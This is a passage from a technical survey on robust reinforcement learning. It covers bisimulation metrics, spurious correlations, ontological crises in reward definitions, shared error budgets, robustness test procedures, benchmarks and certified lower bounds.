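The minimum is over couplings $\lambda$, which are joint distributions over pairs of next states whose marginals are the transition probabilities from $s$ and from $s'$. The best coupling pairs similar next states as much as possible.

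Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that this distance is the value of a constructed robust MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,s')$ and its reward is $(1-\gamma)|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|$. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and consists of the possible couplings for each pair and action. The agent picks actions that reveal differences between the two states, while the adversary picks couplings that keep the pair as similar as possible. The robust Bellman equation for this MDP is the same as the equation for $d$.

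In the corridor example with $\gamma=0.8$, the reward for $a$ differs by 1 between the floors. If a floor never changes, the distance between the two floors satisfies $d=0.2+0.8d$, so $d=1$. If the next floor doesn't depend on the current one, $d=0.2$. Dividing these distances by $1-\gamma$ gives upper bounds of 5 and 1 on the difference in optimal value. The actual differences are 2 and 0.4. The bounds are loose because the metric compares the floors under the action for which they differ most, even though a good policy would never drive fast on a wet floor.

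The equivalence lets robust policy iteration compute the metric. Suilen and Pérez tested this on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid with holes in the ice. On a map with 25 states, value iteration took 333 seconds and policy iteration took 12 to 15. With 100 states, value iteration took 5,298 seconds and policy iteration took 314 to 392. With 400 states, which form 160,000 pairs, value iteration exceeded a two-hour limit and policy iteration ran out of memory. The calculation also needs the rewards and transitions of the separate states, so it can help a designer decide which known states to merge, but it can't find a distinction that was never recorded.

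### Features that happened to occur together

An agent may have all the right features and still learn to treat two of them as interchangeable. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car trained where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Human activity, which the car doesn't observe, affects both brightness and traffic, but neither causes the other. A policy that uses brightness as a substitute for traffic works in training but fails on a night with heavy traffic.

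Such a correlation is called spurious, and a ball around the nominal model handles it badly. If training never includes heavy traffic at night, a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius excludes that case, because the divergence is infinite when a model gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under the nominal model. A large enough total-variation ball includes it, but also allows the same amount of probability to move to any other state, including the worst one. The policy would then guard against many changes that can't happen.

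Ding and colleagues place the uncertainty in the hidden cause. At each step, a confounder $c$, such as the level of human activity, is drawn from a distribution $P^c$, and each feature of the next state depends on the current state, the action and $c$. The uncertainty set contains distributions near $P^c$. Robust Bellman equations still hold, and an optimal policy exists. For a confounder with two values, Ding and colleagues construct problems in which the policy from an ordinary robust MDP falls short by at least $T/8$ over $T$ steps, whatever the radius of its uncertainty set. Rewards in these problems lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is at least an eighth of the largest possible return. The result requires the confounder's distribution to shift by more than one half in total variation, so it doesn't show that ordinary robust MDPs do badly under small shifts.

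In practice, the confounder is unknown. The paper's algorithm, RSC-SAC, approximates a change in it by swapping features between recorded states. It replaces one feature of a state with its value from another state that differs strongly in that feature and little in the rest, such as a night scene with similar roads. A learned model, penalized for using unnecessary features, then predicts the next state and reward. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

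Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks with spurious correlations, then broke those correlations in testing. The table gives average test rewards, scaled so that 1 is the reward SAC, a standard non-robust algorithm, earned in the training environment. The third column covers training with Gaussian noise added to states, and the fourth covers ATLA, which trains against a learned observation adversary.

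| Task | SAC | Gaussian noise | ATLA | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Protecting against small errors often made the policy worse under these shifts. A method that learns features with a bisimulation metric didn't solve the problem either. It scored only 0.27 on Lift before the shift and 0.12 after it.

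The tasks favour RSC-SAC to some extent, since swapping features produces the kind of unfamiliar combination that they test. Swapping can break real causal links, and performance fell sharply when the algorithm altered more than 80% of the data. The method gave no extra protection against strong random noise on Lift, where it scored 0.44 and SAC scored 0.46. States in all the tasks consisted of a small number of variables. With camera images, changing a single pixel would not change the traffic, so the method would first need a representation that separates the meaningful features.

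### When the old states no longer exist

So far, the true states have had fixed rewards, even if the agent couldn't tell the states apart. But the agent may adopt a better model that replaces the states on which the designer defined the reward. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects in an agent's model. De Blanc's example is an agent that should keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal is no longer defined. Unlike in the earlier cases of mis-stated rewards, the designer may have stated the reward perfectly for the old states.

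De Blanc rejects defining the reward on sensor readings, even though they stay the same when the model changes, because designers care about the world and readings are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. He instead looks for a map $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new reward for a state is the average of the old reward $U$ under that distribution.

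The maps between old and new states should preserve the predictions of both models. If we translate a new state into old states, predict the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back, we should get close to the new model's prediction. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, then searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the sum of this mismatch, the mismatch from the same test in the other direction, and the mismatch between predicted sensor readings.

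He tried this on an agent that believes a corridor has four positions and then discovers that it has five. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten searches matched each new end with the corresponding old end and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The new reward is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect. If the old rewards had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

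De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It also can't recover distinctions that affect only the reward. Suppose a building has two rooms with identical layouts and sensor readings, and the designer wants parcels delivered to one of them. Swapping the rooms in the mapping between the old and new models leaves every prediction unchanged, so the method can't determine which room in the new model should carry the reward.

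A reward designed for a coarse model may also be too coarse for a finer one. If the old map divides a corridor into ten-metre sections and rewards the robot for reaching the last one, every position in that section may get the same reward in the new model. The designer may have wanted the robot to stop at the door but couldn't express this in the old model. Making the reward rise smoothly towards the door would add a preference that the old reward doesn't contain.

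Later work often assumes that a model's ontology can be translated into a person's. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a linear map can do this for a capable model, and learns a return function under that assumption. This makes the learning problem manageable, but a linear map can't supply a distinction that the person relies on and the model lacks.

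No distance from the nominal model can measure a change of ontology without a map between the old and new states. A norm ball around a reward function is defined by comparing rewards for the same state, and the old and new models have no states in common. Once a map is chosen, the distance depends on it. With the two identical rooms, a new reward for the north room is at distance 0 from the old one under one map, and at distance 1 under the map that swaps the rooms. Transition probabilities have the same problem, because the old and new ones are distributions over different sets.

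Bisimulation metrics can compare states from different MDPs, but only if both MDPs have rewards, and the rewards of the new states are what the designer is trying to find. Leaving out the reward term doesn't help, because $d=0$ for every pair of states then satisfies the metric's defining equation, so the metric can't distinguish any states.

A designer who can list several plausible maps can still use the methods for uncertain rewards, because each map turns the old reward into a reward function on the new states. In the two-room example, choosing a room by coin toss would guarantee half the reward on average, and asking the designer which room they meant would guarantee all of it.

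## Covering several errors at once and testing the result

A delivery robot may have worn tyres, an outdated reward table and a faulty sensor at the same time. To guard against all three, a designer can give each component its own error limit or set one error budget for all three, in which case a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the others.

### Separate limits or one budget

In the wet-floor example, the reward for a fast trip fell from 12 to 11 and the chance of getting stuck rose from 0.1 to 0.15. Driving slowly became the better policy only when both errors occurred together. Separate limits on the two errors let the adversary push both to their maximum at once. This is appropriate if a wet floor causes both errors, but if the reward depends on electricity prices and the chance of getting stuck depends on tyre wear, both errors are unlikely to reach their limits together.

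To set a shared budget, measure each error as a fraction of its limit and cap the total:

| Largest total error | Guaranteed value of driving fast | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | Fast |
| 1.41 | 44.3 | Slow |
| 2 (separate limits) | 42.3 | Slow |

Which policy is better changes at a total of about 1.22. Driving slowly loses 5 points if the nominal model is right, so the designer should choose the total carefully.

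Setting a separate limit on each component's error makes the policy more cautious as the number of components grows. Suppose four independent errors each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding their limit in the harmful direction. The chance that all four exceed their limits together is about four in ten million, yet the policy must be designed for the case where all four are at their limits.

The middle row of the table follows a rule that Goyal and Grand-Clement use for errors in transition factors. Each of a factor's $S$ entries may be off by up to $\tau$, but the absolute errors may total at most $\sqrt S\,\tau$. They base this on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors typically grows with the square root of their number. For two components, the rule gives a total of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

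If the reward and transition errors share a budget $B$ within each state-action pair, the set remains (s,a)-rectangular. The robust backup only needs to find the most harmful split:

$$\min_{0\le t\le B}\big[\,r_{\min}(s,a;t)+\gamma\,v_{\min}(s,a;B-t)\,\big].$$

Here $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the adversary can produce with budget $t$, and $v_{\min}$ is the lowest expected next value it can produce with the rest of the budget. A budget shared across states breaks rectangularity. Xu and colleagues describe a compromise, the k-rectangular set. Once the models at some states are fixed, at most $k$ different uncertainty sets are possible for the other states, so an algorithm can keep track of which one applies. Observation errors don't fit into this backup.

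A designer who is unsure of the transition budget can bound the effect of a larger one without solving the problem again. Ho and colleagues prove that raising the budget in a state from $\kappa$ to $\kappa'$ lowers the result of one robust backup by at most $\omega^*(\kappa'-\kappa)$, where $\omega^*$ comes from the solution at the original budget.

### A joint penalty for rewards and transitions

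The policy penalty that replaces an adversary for uncertain rewards has a counterpart for uncertain rewards and transitions together. Derman and colleagues put a ball of radius $\alpha^r_s$ around the rewards in each state and a separate ball of radius $\alpha^P_s$ around its transition probabilities. For $L_2$ balls, the robust value equals the ordinary value with this regulariser subtracted at every step:

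$$\Omega_{v}(\pi_s)=\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r_s+\gamma\,\alpha^P_s\,\|v\|\big).$$

As with reward errors alone, the norm of the action probabilities, $\|\pi_s\|$, favours mixing actions, and the reward radius enters without further scaling. The transition radius is multiplied by the discount factor, because transition errors take effect one step later, and by the norm of the value function, because a wrong next state can reduce the return more when that norm is larger.

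For the delivery robot, the nominal values of 50 and 25 have a norm of 55.9. With a reward radius of 1 and a transition radius of 0.05, the first backup subtracts $1+0.8\times0.05\times55.9=3.24$ from the value of a deterministic choice. If the two errors shared one elliptical budget, the penalty would be the square root of the sum of the squared terms, $\sqrt{1^2+2.24^2}=2.45$.

The penalty is also too large because the ball includes errors that don't sum to zero, so the worst-case "probabilities" may not add up to one. A valid error can only move probability from running to stuck, which would give a penalty of 1.71 instead of 3.24. Adding a constant to every reward also raises $\|v\|$ and hence the penalty, although it doesn't change which policy is best. Derman and colleagues note that later work restricts the set to valid probabilities, which makes policies less conservative but takes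 more computation.

Because the penalty depends on $v$, repeated backups converge only if the transition radius is small enough. Each backup multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma(1+\alpha^P\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, so a sufficient condition is

$$\alpha^P<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}}.$$

The limit is 0.18 for the two-state robot at $\gamma=0.8$, but only 0.001 for 100 states at $\gamma=0.99$. Derman and colleagues' proof that the resulting policy is optimal relies on a second condition. They write it as a minimum over unit vectors and call its interpretation unclear, but it reduces to requiring that the radius not exceed the smallest nominal transition probability in the state. With a larger radius, some errors in the ball would make a probability negative. Taken literally, the condition allows no transition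 error wherever some next state is impossible, as when the robot drives slowly.

The method's main advantage is speed. Derman and colleagues evaluated a random policy on a five-by-five maze. Ordinary evaluation took 0.008 seconds, evaluation with the penalty took 0.02 seconds, and direct robust evaluation took 54.8 seconds. The two robust methods gave the same values. Finding a policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 98 to 119 seconds with direct robust planning. The direct method called an optimisation solver at every step, so a specialised algorithm would narrow the gap. With neural networks, one learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with the penalty and 7.6 with the direct method.

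Policies trained with the penalty performed about as well under changed physics as those from direct robust training. The tests changed quantities such as gravity and mass but never the reward, so they did not check the reward half of the joint guarantee.

### Methods that face more than one error

Planning by simulation can use the same kind of set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from simulated runs. The method gives transitions and rewards separate budgets, and at each branch of the tree it adds the worst expected reward to the discounted worst next value. With $n$ simulated runs, the error in the estimated value of the starting state shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, as in ordinary tree search, so halving the error takes four times as many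 runs.

The theory covers both kinds of error, but the experiments tested only errors in transitions. Even a test of "reward robustness" in option pricing changed the probability that the price rises. On Frozen Lake, the planners assumed a 0.3 chance of slipping. When the true chance was 0.1, the ordinary planner succeeded in 15% of runs and the best robust version in 58%. At 0.5, the figures were 7% and 20%. The robust planner also succeeded more often when the assumed chance was correct, by 32% to 10%, so much of its advantage did not come from handling model error. As slipping became more common, its success rate fell by a larger proportion than the ordinary planner's.

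*Robust Successor Features* adapts to a new model instead of preparing for the worst one. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so a new reward requires only new weights on the features. The method adds a second set of weights for the transitions. Its bound on the loss multiplies reward mismatch by a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, while transition mismatch appears in terms proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma=0.9$, these fractions equal 10, 100 and 1,000.

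An earlier study shows that two kinds of noise can cause far more failures together than separately. In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Their curriculum started without noise and increased it whenever the agents had learned to cope. The agents succeeded 93% of the time with the strongest observation noise tested and 96% with the strongest action noise. With both, they succeeded 26% of the time, compared with about 89% if the two had caused failures independently.

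Training for a second error also reduced agents' tolerance of the first. Agents trained on observation noise alone still succeeded 94% of the time at a noise level of 1.1, while those also trained with reward noise succeeded only 81% of the time at a lower level of 0.85. Agrawal and colleagues left out results for three kinds of noise at once because the combination made learning difficult.

### A test procedure

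Every test should score the policy with the same reward, chosen before anything is disturbed. This should be the intended reward or the closest available measure of it. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, can disturb observations, actions, rewards and physics, but keeps the same musical objective. If the disturbed reward also scores the policy, the return can fall even though the behaviour hasn't changed. Rescoring the recorded episodes with the original reward reveals this mistake, because the loss disappears. Testing reward errors also requires new training runs, since noise in the reward cannot affect a finished policy that doesn't use the reward.

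The next step is to disturb one component at a time. A disturbance can easily affect more than it should. *OmniPiano* adds noise to the observed hands and keys but not to the fingering targets, since changing those would change what the agent is supposed to play. To catch unintended effects, one can run a disturbed and an undisturbed episode from the same random seed and compare the logs at the first disturbed step. If the disturbance is an observation error, the true states should be identical and only the readings should differ.

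Tests should increase each error from zero to beyond the largest plausible size, because at a single size all methods may pass or all may fail, leaving their scores nearly equal. The range should come from measurements where possible, because published ranges vary enormously. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark, lists one range for the mass of a robot's links from 0.81 to 1.17 times the nominal value and another from 0.03 to 32 times. Plots should show returns as well as the percentage lost, because a policy that falls from 50 to 40 loses a smaller share than one that falls from 100 to 60 but still has the lower return.

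The next test is to train a new adversary against the finished policy, since one left over from training may be weak because the policy has already adapted to it. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses an attack that needs less computation, replacing each next state with the nearby state that the agent's own value function rates lowest. At the largest perturbation size tested, the paper's method lost 37.9% of its performance, while two baselines lost 73.6% and 84.0%. But if the value function is wrong, this attack can miss the worst state and make the method look more robust than it is. A trained adversary is too weak if it does no more harm than random noise of the same size, or if the policy's return is still falling when the adversary's training stops. Training several adversaries from different starting points reduces the risk of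 relying on a weak one.

Tests that combine errors should follow the separate tests of each component. With four components and five error sizes each, testing every combination takes 625 tests. Testing every pair takes 150, but can miss failures that occur only when three errors are present. The error sizes should be ones the policy can handle separately, because if one error already ruins the policy, adding another barely changes the score and the test can't show how the errors interact.

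Finally, results should include ordinary performance alongside the worst case. A delivery robot that always drives slowly may score the same when its sensor fails, so ranking policies by their drop in score would put it first, even though it scores 5 points less than the usual policy when the sensor works. The lowest result also tends to fall as the number of adversaries grows, so every method should be tested against the same number. *RobustRLlib* averages episodes within each training run and then reports the mean and spread across runs, which shows how much the results depend on luck in training. Some of its configurations apply disturbances only during training, so they test whether the agent can learn despite the disturbances, not whether the finished policy can withstand them.

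### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that can carry out most of this procedure. It has more than sixty tasks from eleven sets, including walking robots, mazes, robot arms, dexterous hands, and tasks with safety limits or several agents. Users can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, though not every task supports every kind of disturbance. A disturbance may be random noise, an adversary's choice, or a change in the robot's body or surroundings. Users can combine several disturbances and apply them at every step, once per episode or at chosen intervals.

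Gu and colleagues compared ten algorithms in five groups:

| Algorithms | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC (standard) | Noise in observations or actions | Returns fell as noise grew, especially when it appeared only in testing |
| OMPO (for changing dynamics) | Changing gravity and wind, or body shape | Returns were much lower than in a stable environment |
| RSC (for spurious correlations), ATLA (for observation errors), DBC (uses a bisimulation metric) | Linked changes, such as an object's position and colour | RSC was the most stable |
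| PCRPO and CRPO (with safety limits) | Noise in actions or the observed safety cost | CRPO deteriorated quickly; PCRPO did better with noise than without |
| MAPPO and IPPO (several agents) | Noise in observations, actions or rewards | Both deteriorated |

Their scores are shown as learning curves, with no table of final returns. They come from only three training runs per method for single agents and five for groups, so small differences between methods mean little. The usual measure was performance in the deployment environment, not the worst case over a set.

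In one test, Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary. It received the observation and reward and returned an observation altered within fixed limits. This lowered PPO's return on Ant more than uniform noise did, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. They did not train the language model against the policy, so a trained adversary might find more damaging attacks.

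### Whether robustness carries over

The published comparisons in Robust-Gymnasium don't answer this question directly. Doing so would require training one policy against each kind of error and testing every policy against all the others. The nearest evidence is that ATLA, designed for observation errors, was less stable than RSC when the environment changed. Other experiments add pieces:

| Trained for | Tested on | Result |
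|---|---|---|
| Action errors (Tessler and colleagues) | Changed body mass | Better than the baseline on most simulated robots |
| Observation errors (ATLA, tested by Ding and colleagues) | Broken correlations between features | Better than SAC on four tasks, worse on four |
| Broken correlations (RSC-SAC, the same method as RSC) | Strong random noise on Lift | No gain: 0.44 against 0.46 for SAC |
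| Changed transitions (*Robust Successor Features*) | Changed transitions and rewards | Best action in 91.3% of states |
| Changed rewards (*Robust Successor Features*) | Changed transitions and rewards | Best action in 86.8% of states |

Protection against action errors probably also helps when the robot's mass changes, because action errors and mass changes both alter how the robot moves in response to a command. A misread sensor and a broken correlation have less in common, which is consistent with ATLA's mixed results.

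The last two rows come from a small grid with 620 combinations of slipperiness and step cost. A version trained on changes in both chose the best action in 93.6% of states. It had four training environments, compared with two for each restricted version, so some of its advantage may come from the extra variety. All versions received the true parameters of each test environment, which a robust policy would not have. The experiment measures average adaptation, so it provides little evidence about the worst case.

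With so little evidence of transfer, a designer should test every component that may be wrong, including those the training method was not meant to cover.

### What a certificate adds

Testing against an adversary, however strong, gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because an untried disturbance might do more harm. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the return that holds for every disturbance in the set.

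Suppose a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its observations has an average return of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. With the disturbance budget from the earlier Gaussian-noise example, the loss is at most 5, so the certificate is 75. If the strongest adversary tested lowers the return to 78, the true worst case is between 75 and 78. A wide gap would mean that the adversary is weak, the bound is loose, or both.

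The figure of 80 is an average over sample episodes, so it has its own sampling error. With 1,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on this error, puts the true average above 75.2 with 99% confidence. The certificate then falls to 70.2, or to 73.5 with 10,000 episodes.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* derives certificates for exponential utility, a criterion that can give poor episodes extra weight. Computing the exact worst case is hard, so the paper allows any distribution of episodes within a limited divergence of the undisturbed one. This makes the problem convex, and its dual gives a computable bound. In the experiments, increasing risk aversion during training first raised the certified bound, then lowered it as the policies became too cautious. The same happened when the evaluation was risk-neutral.

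The robust value from exact dynamic programming is also a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's expected return under the modeled errors. A neural network's estimate of that value may be too high, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

A certificate applies only to the errors in its set. The certificate for noisy observations assumes that the transitions and rewards are modeled correctly and that the disturbances stay within budget. If the delivery robot's sensor sometimes freezes and repeats an old reading, the error may exceed that budget. A trial run in the building could reveal this, but the proof could not.
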